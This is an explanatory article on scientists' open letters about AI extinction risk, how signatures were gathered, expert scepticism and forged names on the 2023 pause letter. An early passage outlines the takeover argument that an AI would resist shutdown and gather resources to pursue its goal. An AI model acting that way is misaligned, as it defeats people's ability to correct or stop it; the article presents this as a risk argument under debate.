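# Scientists' open letters on AI extinction risk: how eminent signatures were gathered, and what they show

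## The dismissal the letters were written to answer

Since 2015, people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control have published a series of open letters about it and asked famous scientists to sign them. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called for research on making AI systems do what people want. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May 2023, a single 22-word sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, signed both. The organisers wanted such names because AI researchers and the public alike had usually dismissed the fear as science fiction.

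Extinction risk means the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The wider phrase "existential risk" also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of AI. The argument for taking either seriously goes roughly like this. Nothing in physics limits intelligence to brains, so machines may come to outperform people at every kind of thinking, including AI research. Each generation of machines could then design a better one, and progress could run far ahead of anyone's ability to check it, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. A system with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot finish its task if it is off, and a reason to gather resources, since they help with most tasks. If it also outmatches people at planning, persuasion and designing weapons, they may not get a second chance to correct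 it.

Unlike most of the films, the argument does not involve malice. Every step is open to dispute, and the early ones are predictions about technology that nobody had built in 2015. Some researchers now think those predictions are about to be tested. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who signed the 2015 letter as a Berkeley graduate student, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

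Before 2015 it was easy to dismiss the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, partly for good reasons. Films had shown robot uprisings for decades, so people who read the claim in a newspaper, perhaps beside a picture of the Terminator, were likely to take it for science fiction. Some advocates also made the idea easier to dismiss. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the modern idea of a technological "singularity" to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist who also wrote science fiction. In 1983 Vinge announced that the singularity was inevitable, while holding that the technical process leading to it was unimportant and could not yet be predicted. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, drew a curve of accelerating progress from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s, and critics accused him of preaching a religion. Kurzweil welcomed the merger, but to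 people outside the field the optimists and pessimists looked much alike. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made a more careful case for the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

People make the science-fiction dismissal when they reject concern about AI catastrophe because it resembles films and novels, without examining the argument. This is poor logic, since whether a novelist has imagined an event has no bearing on whether it will happen. It is more reasonable as a rule of thumb. Nobody can examine every alarming claim, and a quick first filter is to look at who believes it. If novelists, futurists and philosophers believe something about a technical field and the people who work in the field do not, that is some evidence against it. The letters were meant to show that people who work in AI shared the concern.

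### Sceptics inside the field

The people in the field really were sceptical. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The society's page for the study, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. They conferred by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

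*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panellists doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, a singularity or "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The chairs traced public concern to popular novels and movies, and treated Kurzweil's utopia and the robot uprising as similarly radical views. One subgroup proposed outreach to tell people about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and direct their attention to shorter-term problems.

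The panel did more than dismiss the idea as science fiction. Its members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and some wanted technical work to define it better. They agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. They also had a substantive reason for calm, because AI researchers found their own progress disappointing. But the interim report contains no argument about control. Horvitz and Selman mention a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" without explaining it, and they spend more words on where the public got the idea than on whether it is wrong.

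In slides for a talk titled *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?*, Selman later recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel found them too alarmist. Five years after the panel, he saw a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. Eight of the 25 panellists, including both chairs, are among the prominent signatories of the 2015 letter. This was a smaller change of position than it seems, since the letter asked only for research and the panel had already favoured some research in 2009. Horvitz's signature on the 2023 extinction statement is harder to reconcile with the panel's view.

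David Krueger met the same scepticism when he was a master's student. He was already worried about extinction in 2013, when he joined the University of Montreal to study deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons for not worrying, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. He found that most had not thought about it, though a few welcomed being replaced. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would eat the earth, and the others at the table looked at him as though he were mad.

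The argument intensified after Bostrom's book. Bengio, who was one of Krueger's supervisors and has since changed his mind, attributed the concern to people reading too much science fiction. He played it down on Canadian radio and sent his research group an article criticising the 2015 letter. Krueger objected by email, and the thread ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. Krueger remembers an argument from the lab that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. All this is Krueger's account, which may be unreliable because he gave it years later and was a party to the quarrel, having gone on to initiate the extinction statement. Bengio's position was mixed, since he signed the 2015 letter himself.

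### Four famous names, 2014

An early attempt to answer the dismissal with eminent names was an article in the London newspaper The Independent on 1 May 2014. Its headline began "Stephen Hawking", though it had four authors. *Transcendence*, a film with Johnny Depp about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas, and Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) warned that it was tempting to dismiss such machines as "mere science fiction". Doing so, they wrote, might be "our worst mistake in history".

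They start with examples newspaper readers would have seen, such as self-driving cars, Siri and a computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They move on to autonomous weapons and lost jobs, and then to the long term, where they repeat the point about physics and cite the mathematician Irving Good, who had described self-improving machines in 1965. Their main point is that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". They then imagine an alien civilisation sending word that it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it will leave the lights on. They don't estimate how likely the bad outcome is or explain why a machine would resist control. At the end, they ask only that everyone consider what they can do.

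So the article depended heavily on the credentials printed below it, though only one of the four signatories, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, worked in AI. Hawking was the most famous physicist alive, Frank Wilczek had a Nobel Prize in physics, and Max Tegmark was a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They also complained that little serious research went on outside four non-profit institutes, which they named, and they had ties to at least two of these. Moss (2014), announcing the article for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Tegmark belonged to the Future of Life Institute. The newspaper mentioned the signatories' prizes but not their board memberships.

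Using the film for publicity also had the drawback of tying the warning to science fiction. A version of the text was already circulating in April, and the blogger Eugene Wei shared it approvingly as *We should take Skynet seriously*, after the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. The dismissal persisted for years. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told the US Congress in 2024 that policy conversations often treated human-level AI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy".

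### The organisers, the laureates and the letters

Unlike an article with four authors, an open letter can be very short and its list of names can keep growing. In *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, its report on a 2026 letter, The Next Web wrote, "The names are the story."

Two non-profits organised most of the relevant letters. The Future of Life Institute, founded by Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, works on the risks of powerful technologies and has made open letters a speciality. Its index, *FLI Open Letters*, lists more than a dozen, several of them on nuclear and autonomous weapons. The Center for AI Safety, directed by Dan Hendrycks, does research and advocacy on what it calls societal-scale risks from AI.

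Organisers most like to put the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, beside a signature. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award for their work on deep learning. Hinton, an emeritus professor at Toronto, joined Google in 2013, left it in May 2023 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Bengio is a professor in Montreal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes Hinton and Bengio as the most cited computer scientists in the world. LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory when he signed the 2015 letter, and he has since been the sceptic among the three. He did not sign a scientists' letter of October 2026 because he blames recent AI incidents on engineering errors, TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reported. Russell has no Turing Award, but he and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: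 A Modern Approach*.

The signature counts need some caution. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports just over 70 names on the 2015 letter on 11 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's website now dates the letter 28 October, although the Institute's own announcement, Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, is also from 11 January. Counts can also fall, as with the Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which had 31,810 signatures in August 2026 but 33,705 in an older copy of the same page. The Institute's main site and the website for its *Statement on Superintelligence* give totals for that statement that differ by more than 60,000. Bloomberg covered the statement's release in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A published name is also not always a verified signature, which the Future of Life Institute (2016)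 defines as one it has confirmed by direct contact or through the person's own public declaration.

Where no organiser's total was available, the figures in the table come from the press or from people who copied the lists. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported "hundreds" of signatories to the extinction statement. The Hill reported that the "right to warn" letter had 13 signatories, six of them anonymous, and according to the New York Post (2024) 11 of the 13 were current or former OpenAI staff. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* covered a staff protest about military AI. The July 2026 letter had 1,134 names at launch, according to The Next Web, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from launch day, shows 267 of the names as anonymous. Habertürk's *Bilim insanlarından yapay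 zekâ için uluslararası denetim çağrısı* repeated the Reuters figure for October. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the logos of trade unions, religious groups and campaign organisations, and the Institute's site hides the declaration's count.

| Date | Letter | Organiser or signing group | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence (the 2015 letter) | Future of Life Institute | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | 11,251 on 6 September 2026 |
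| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments (the pause letter) | Future of Life Institute | Halt training of models beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 on 3 August 2026 |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk (the extinction statement) | Center for AI Safety | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority | No total on the organiser's page on 15 January 2026; "hundreds" at release (Los Angeles Times) |
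| June 2024 | "Right to warn" letter | Current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Protect employees who speak out about risks | 13 in June 2024 (The Hill) |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | 71,390 on the statement's site on 26 July 2026; 134,015 on the Institute's site on 3 August 2026 |
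| Early 2026 | We Will Not Be Divided | Staff of Google and OpenAI | Resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use | Nearly 1,000 (TechRadar) |
| March 2026 | The Pro-Human AI Declaration | Coalition including the Future of Life Institute | Keep humans in charge of AI | Count hidden on 6 September 2026 |
| 28 July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Staff of frontier AI companies | US support for tools that could slow AI development if needed | 1,134 on 28 July 2026 (The Next Web); 1,324 by 2 August (Willison) |
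| October 2026 | Scientists' letter on AI with cyberattack capabilities | Scientists from 34 countries | An international body to set safety standards and record incidents | About 400 in October 2026 (Habertürk) |

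## The 2015 letter, and the difference between eminence and expertise

Signatories can bring three things to a letter about AI: general eminence, expertise in AI, and expertise in the question of AI risk. Stephen Hawking brought general eminence to the 2015 letter. Almost everyone knew he was brilliant, but his work was on black holes. The signatories with AI expertise had spent years building or studying AI systems. They included Stuart Russell, Eric Horvitz, Peter Norvig, the AAAI's president Tom Dietterich and the three founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. Expertise in the question, meaning knowledge of how future AI might behave and whether people could control it, would be the most useful.

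A researcher can build excellent speech recognisers without ever asking what a system much more capable than its designers would do, and most of the researchers Krueger met in Montreal had never asked. A philosopher can study that question for ten years and never train a neural network. In 2015 it was also hard to tell whether anyone was an expert on the question, because experts are usually judged by their record of being right, and nobody could have such a record about machines that did not exist.

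*The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's booklet for the conference where the letter began, includes biographies of several people who had studied the danger. Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, had done his doctoral work on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. Benja Fallenstein worked on the mathematics of an AI that reasons about future versions of itself. Nick Hay, a doctoral student of Russell's, wanted to know how a system could learn to share human values. Others, like Nick Bostrom, worked at institutes whose founders already thought the danger serious. Deferring to them is difficult because people who thought the danger silly had little reason to study it. Most AI researchers had no such bias but had not studied the question.

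### A private conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute gathered the first signatures at its first conference, in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. A scientific committee of eleven, nine of whom worked in AI, convened the conference, according to the programme in the Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The committee included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. Jaan Tallinn, the Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk provided money and organisational help. The organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission. About 70 researchers came, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

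Max Tegmark explained the meeting's purpose in his book *Life 3.0*, as quoted in the study guide SuperSummary: "Our goal was to shift the AI-safety conversation from worrying to working". He meant that people should stop bickering about how worried to be and agree on research projects they could start at once. The programme fits this aim, since most sessions dealt with economics, law and the prospects for human-level AI. The organisers left the question of whether machines would have goals of their own to a single session late on the Sunday, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The speakers were Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, and the panel included the novelist Vernor Vinge.

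Much of the recruiting happened through personal acquaintance. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015) traces one connection to 2011, when Tallinn heard Demis Hassabis of DeepMind give a talk, introduced himself, and soon afterwards invested in the company. Hassabis later showed him a program that had learned the arcade game *Breakout* and played it with ruthless efficiency. Tallinn told the conference that he had felt he was watching "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin". Nine DeepMind researchers signed the letter. Tallinn, who helped pay for the conference, had also invested in the company whose researchers provided some of the letter's best signatures. That was not improper, but the signatures did not come from strangers who had reached the same view independently.

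### A text that LeCun and Musk could both sign

The letter is four paragraphs long. The signatories call for research on how to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and their strongest sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They suggest that AI might help to end disease and poverty. They never mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and they cite the sceptical 2009 panel as a forerunner. The alarming material is in the attached research document, which has a section on superintelligence.

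The letter was mild enough that people could sign it while disagreeing about nearly everything that worried the organisers. On 19 November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner, where Yann LeCun and other Facebook staff tried to talk him out of his fear of AI. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, according to LeCun's account in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (The New York Times, 2018). Musk and LeCun both signed the letter, because they could both want more research while disagreeing about what it would find.

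Signing also required little sacrifice, since scientists who ask for more research in their own field are not speaking against their own interests. On 15 January Musk gave the Institute $10 million for research of the kind the letter recommended. According to Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015), AI researchers could apply for grants from 22 January.

CSER's 11 January announcement lists some of the first signatories: Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz, the DeepMind founders, Norvig and other Google staff, then Bostrom and a few more safety researchers, then Hawking and Musk, both advisers to CSER. It does not list Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or LeCun. None of the three has a biography in the conference booklet, so they probably missed the Puerto Rico conference and signed later.

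Nobody can reconstruct the exact order in which people signed the Future of Life Institute letter. *AI Magazine*, the AAAI's journal, reprinted it in its Winter 2015 issue, and the editors wrote that they gave the earliest names in the order of signing. That is hard to believe, because the names run by occupation, with AI professors and company founders first, then entrepreneurs, then philosophers and safety researchers, and Tegmark and his fellow organisers near the bottom. Someone seems to have chosen this order. Russell is first and the three future Turing laureates are eleventh to thirteenth. Musk is 37th, Bostrom 45th and Hawking 46th. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had written about the control of superintelligent AI for years, is 48th. The organisers put AI expertise at the top, and most of the people who had worked longest on the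 question below the celebrities, which made sense as a reply to those who dismissed the concern as science fiction.

The journal's online record of the Future of Life Institute letter gives ten authors, but these are just the first ten names on the list. They do not include Carla Gomes, a Cornell computer scientist who, according to *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* (Ju, 2015), helped write the letter with Selman.

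The list grew from just over 70 names on 11 January to nearly 7,000 when the Winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine* went to press. Those signatories described themselves as computer scientists and engineers, but also as artists, futurists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. The counter on the Future of Life Institute page has since reached 11,251, though a sentence lower down still says "over 8,000". The later signatures therefore show that many people liked the text, but they probably add little expertise of either kind.

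The page's date of 28 October 2015 is almost certainly a quirk of the website. The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), a page about the January conference, is dated 2 January, but the page with the full programme is dated 12 October. Staff probably re-posted older material that autumn, and the site gave it new dates.

### Hawking and Musk in the headlines

Reporters reversed the order of the list. The report *Scientists sign open letter focusing on AI dangers, benefits* had a headline that began "Elon Musk and scientists agree", and a line below it about the need to maintain "meaningful control", a phrase that is not in the letter. Its writer also mentioned Musk's fear of a *Terminator*-style future. World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015) introduced the signatories with Musk and Hawking, then described machines conquering humanity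 as a staple of science fiction. Reporters had treated the 2014 article by Hawking, Russell and colleagues in the same way. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* quotes CNBC's headline for it: "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking."

The *Popular Science* writer was furious about all this. He called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and complained that neither the BBC nor CNET had quoted any of the researchers who helped prepare it. The researchers he reached were also unhappy. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Institute, told him they had wanted to show AI researchers as "a community of responsible people". Selman said the letter was partly meant to calm the press. Superintelligence was one thing to worry about, he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us".

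The writer was right about the letter's text, but less so about its organisers. He soon had to add an update, because Musk had announced his $10 million and was talking about scenarios in which civilisation never recovers. The Institute's own conference had held a session on such scenarios. Reporters who wrote about catastrophe misdescribed the letter, but they were broadly right about what worried some of the people behind it.

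"Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk told reporters, according to Wired. "I agree with them." The researchers' authority supported Musk on this modest point, but his fame then linked their names to his much stronger fears.

### What AI researchers told reporters

Andrew Ng, who had been on the 2009 panel and was by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought the whole discussion of superintelligence was "a distraction from the conversation about…serious issues", above all jobs. *AI Won't End the World, But It Might Take Your Job* (McMillan, 2015) reports his point that farming's share of American workers took about 200 years to fall from 90 per cent to about 2 per cent, and that he expected AI to displace people much faster. Ng was not among the prominent signatories, but some who had signed raised similar concerns. Murray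 Shanahan of Imperial College, who sat on the conference committee, told Wired that the prosaic effects of AI needed attention within a few years. Itamar Arel, a deep-learning entrepreneur, signed soon after reading the letter and gave the loss of blue-collar jobs as his concern.

Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015) reported three signatories playing down the danger. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, said the field was "a long way away from building anything that could be a concern". LeCun stressed how difficult human-level AI would be. Bengio said his colleagues were worried about fear-mongering, which might put off students and investors, and he feared that "crazy people" who believed the claims might attack researchers. The magazine's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported that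 Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence. LeCun partly defended Musk in that article, though, calling his comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted".

These quotations come from a magazine with a strong view of its own, but they are still important evidence. If a signatory said around the same time that the feared event was remote, readers cannot take the signature as a sign of alarm. Even the conference's hosts were reassuring. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of CSER, wrote in an explanation of the letter, published in January by the Cambridge humanities centre CRASSH, that human-level AI was "decades away, or possibly even centuries".

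Most of this is a forecast, so it is fair to ask whether AI expertise made it better. Selman gave the best reason to think so. He told *Popular Science* that people who had spent 20 or 30 years in the field had a better feel for complexity than newcomers. In many problems the number of possibilities multiplies with each variable, so a machine with far more computing power can handle only a few more variables, and a program that improves itself may face the same limit. This is a real argument against an intelligence explosion, and it draws on knowledge that Hawking and Musk did not have. But Selman also doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, because the barriers might be fundamental, and that doubt now looks much weaker. His expertise helped him identify the real obstacles in 2015, but it was a poor guide to how long they would last.

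Other critics criticized the outsiders directly. In April TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder, was "poisoning the well" over something he did not understand, like Musk, Hawking and Gates before him. It also said that real AI is not HAL or Skynet. Wozniak, Musk and Hawking had all signed the letter, but Russell and Dietterich, whom the writer could not have dismissed so easily, had not given reporters such frightening quotations.

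The mild text attracted people whose support sceptics could not attribute to films: the AAAI's president, both chairs of the 2009 panel, the standard textbook's authors and the heads of industrial laboratories. Their names made research on controlling AI respectable, and Musk's money paid for some of it. The outsiders brought most of the attention, including the coverage that featured robots. The letter was at best half a success as a reply to those who dismissed AI risk as science fiction, because the people with AI expertise had not endorsed the claim being dismissed. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, written for the Institute that December, says that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of the year but "that all changed quickly". The signatures support a smaller claim, that many researchers now thought safety worth studying. Surveys would be needed to show how many were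 worried.

People who already feared extinction seem to have been delighted anyway. A poster on LessWrong, a forum with many such members, read the guest list in *Slides online from The Future of AI* and welcomed "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream".

### The Asilomar Principles, 2017

Two years later the Institute used the method again with a stronger text. In January 2017 it brought AI researchers and others to Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had met, to vote on a list of proposed principles. The organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants approved. Some, on research funding and shared benefits, were close to the 2015 letter, but others went well beyond it. One calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and another calls for strict control of systems that can improve or copy themselves.

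The explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the heads of AI laboratories agreed to the principles, as did researchers sceptical of existential risk, such as LeCun. The phrase about proportion helps to explain how the sceptics could agree. Somebody who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can accept the principle and conclude that almost no planning is needed. The organisers had therefore got eminent AI researchers to endorse a text that mentioned existential risk, which they had not managed in 2015, but those researchers did not have to say that the risk was large.

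Agreement was also easier in 2015. Speaking after the 2023 pause letter, in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, Anthony Aguirre, another of the Institute's founders, remembered the mood in Puerto Rico as positive and collegial. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he said. The Institute had also not yet asked AI laboratories to pause their research. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark said that he wanted to speed up the work on safety, not slow down AI research.

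## False and unverified names on the March 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released two weeks earlier. The Institute asked prominent people to sign, and it put a form on its website where anyone else could add a name. The list soon included several people who had not signed, including the head of OpenAI and the president of China.

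A signature is authentic if the person named gave it, even if they doubt parts of the letter. Authenticity comes first because Yoshua Bengio's expertise adds nothing to a letter he never signed. With a famous name, readers need to know only that the right person signed. An unknown name gets most of its weight from the job listed beside it, so the job has to be real too. Reporters were wary of the listed jobs. Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, mentioned a handful of signatories who "said they hailed from Google and Microsoft".

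### From the leak to the frozen list

The letter is dated 22 March but became public on the night of Tuesday 28 March. Journalists had received it under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) appeared in TIME at 12:01 a.m. New York time, so the embargo probably ended at midnight.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that someone shared the letter on social media too early, and that people "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before the Institute was ready to publish it widely. The form was evidently already working, and the site seems to have displayed submitted names before anyone at the Institute had read them.

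The first false names were the most misleading. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, on the website Pirate Wires, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, were at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Perrigo saw Altman's name appear and then disappear on the Tuesday. An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, denied that Altman had signed, according to a Bloomberg story republished by the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2023). The Institute also told Reuters that he had not signed (Narayan, Hu and Coulter, 2023, *Musk, experts urge pause on AI systems, citing 'risks to society'*).

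When Gorrell emailed the Institute about Altman and Gates, Anthony Aguirre replied that both signatures were fake, and that the Institute had removed them and "tightened our vetting process" as soon as it learned of them. But Altman's name came back after the embargo ended, and the next day the rapper Ja Rule's name seems to have appeared at the top of the list. So the tightened process still let false names through for some hours.

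Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was also briefly on the list. He said on Twitter that he had not signed, and his name was removed. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* includes Xi Jinping among the people impersonated. Forum readers had spotted Xi's entry, which listed several of his foreign decorations and misspelled "People's Republic of China". Nobody was likely to believe that Xi or Ja Rule had signed, but LeCun's signature was much more plausible because he had signed the Institute's 2015 letter.

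The Institute then stopped displaying new signatures. Gorrell copied the notice posted above the names, in which the Institute said that it was still collecting signatures but would not display new ones until its checks could "catch up". It gave high demand as the reason and did not mention forgeries.

### Which names were real

Aguirre told Bloomberg that the Institute had independently verified "all of the top signatories", and that doing so for the whole list "exceeds our capacity". But on the first day, false signatures for Altman and Gates, and apparently one for Ja Rule, had been at the top, so readers then could not assume that a name there was genuine. *Vice* reported a stronger assurance, that the Institute had verified all signatories "through direct communication". Given Aguirre's statement, this can have been true only of the prominent ones.

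Better evidence that signatures were genuine came from outside the list. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, said in a statement that he had signed, and on the Wednesday he defended the pause at a press conference. Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the AI company Stability AI, said publicly that he had signed. Gorrell noted that a Reuters reporter, Krystal Hu, had confirmed the signatures of Mostaque and Elon Musk. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and well-known critic of the AI industry, and Simeon Campos, who ran an AI safety start-up, explained to Perrigo why they had signed. The only evidence for the historian Yuval Noah Harari's signature was the word of Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, which is weaker because the Institute had an interest in the signature being genuine.

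The Institute's staff consulted Bengio and Stuart Russell on the letter's text, along with the heads of several AI non-profits. According to the FAQs, the other signatories "only found out about the letter when asked to sign". The Institute had therefore approached some people itself, while others, including the impostors, signed through the form. It has not said which of the first thousand or so names belong to people it approached, so outsiders can work this out only for the famous ones.

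### What each check can catch

The Future of Life Institute now says that every published signature goes through several checks. The signatory must confirm an email address, software filters out spam and duplicates, and a member of the Institute's vetting team reviews the entry. Some signatures also get "verified" status, which requires direct contact or a public declaration.

These checks protect against different things. Confirming an email address shows that somebody controls it, but anyone can open a free account in Bill Gates's name. A duplicate filter stops one person from signing repeatedly under one identity, but would do little against fifty invented ones. A human reviewer would have caught Xi Jinping's name immediately and would probably have questioned LeCun's, but would have almost no chance of catching an invented software engineer from Ohio, because nothing about the entry looks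 wrong.

An organiser can check whether the named person signed only through direct contact or a public declaration, and even then needs the right contact details or account. A public declaration has the advantage that readers can check it without trusting the Institute, as they could with Mila's 2023 statement about Bengio.

Most of the names on the pause letter probably belong to real people who signed it, but nobody has confirmed them all. The same is true of most petitions, and it causes little trouble as long as nobody treats an unverified signature from a "professor" or "Google engineer" as evidence of what professors or Google engineers think.

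### Publishing first or holding every name

At first the Institute published names without checking them first and deleted false ones when somebody noticed. This was quick and needed hardly any staff. A list that grows while people watch is itself news, and seeing their names at once may encourage real supporters to share the letter. But the organiser learns of a forgery at about the same time as everyone else, and the deletion reaches fewer people than the original claim. The victims have to help correct the record, as LeCun did when he issued his denial. The method also helps anyone who wants to discredit the letter, since a false name takes a minute to type but may take a phone call to check.

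Under the other design, the organiser holds every name until someone has checked it. The Institute switched to this after the forgeries became public. A spokesperson for the Center for Humane Technology, whose director Tristan Harris had signed, told Bloomberg that new signatures now needed human review before they appeared. Checking delays publication, so the published total lags behind real support in the days when journalists are asking for it.

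The length of the delay depends on how much checking the organiser wants. If staff needed five minutes to contact each signatory, the 1,100 or so names on the list that Tuesday night would have taken about 90 hours, or a long day for ten people. Checking all the names listed in August 2026 the same way would take about 2,650 hours, well over a year of one person's work. Aguirre was therefore right that the Institute could not contact everyone directly. Reading each name before posting it takes far less time. Two people who had run an earlier internet petition checked new names this way every hour or two, and one of them guessed that also emailing the prominent signatories would have delayed their names by 6 to 48 hours.

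The Institute could have stopped the false signatures of Altman, Gates, Xi, LeCun and Ja Rule by having someone read the names and query any famous enough to make a headline. This would have taken little effort, especially as the letter was dated six days before its release and the Institute could have opened the form later than it did. The leak is a partial excuse because it explains why strangers found the form early, but the form would have been just as open to them on the Wednesday.

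### How many people signed

Reported totals range from about 1,000 to more than 33,000 signatures, mostly because the reports date from different times. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (Daily Nous, 2023) gave over 1,100 on the night of Tuesday 28 March, and *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) gave the same figure the next morning. Mathews gave more than 1,300 on Thursday, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 on Friday.

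These totals count only the names on display. An increase of 700 in three days is slow for a letter that was leading news bulletins, and the freeze is probably the reason. The freeze may also explain why the Institute, in FAQs dated 31 March, claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, too many to fit into a total of about 1,800 people. Either the staff were counting signatures they had not yet displayed, or they revised the figures later, which is possible because they described the page as a live document.

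*Vice* gives more than 30,000 signatures, but the rest of its article clearly comes from the letter's first week, so the number is probably a later edit. The counter on the Future of Life Institute's page fell by 1,895 between a copy from February 2026 and one from August, and the Institute does not explain why. It may have removed duplicates, or people may have used the email address it provides for those who find their signatures there in error. One of the two copies may also have loaded an out-of-date number. It is safe to say that the list showed about 1,800 names after three days and somewhat over 30,000 in the long run, and that both figures include signatures the Institute never verified.

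### What the forgeries damaged

The false names also damaged trust among the people the letter was meant to persuade. Several AI workers told Gorrell privately that they were "shocked" by some of the names, and that they "didn't trust any of it" because the list was basically impossible to vet. Gorrell does not name them or say how many there were, so this is thin evidence about the field. Reporters also had to give space to the problem. Perrigo warned that TIME had been unable to verify that all the signatures were genuine, and *Vice* mentioned the fake signatories in its second paragraph, before any argument about AI.

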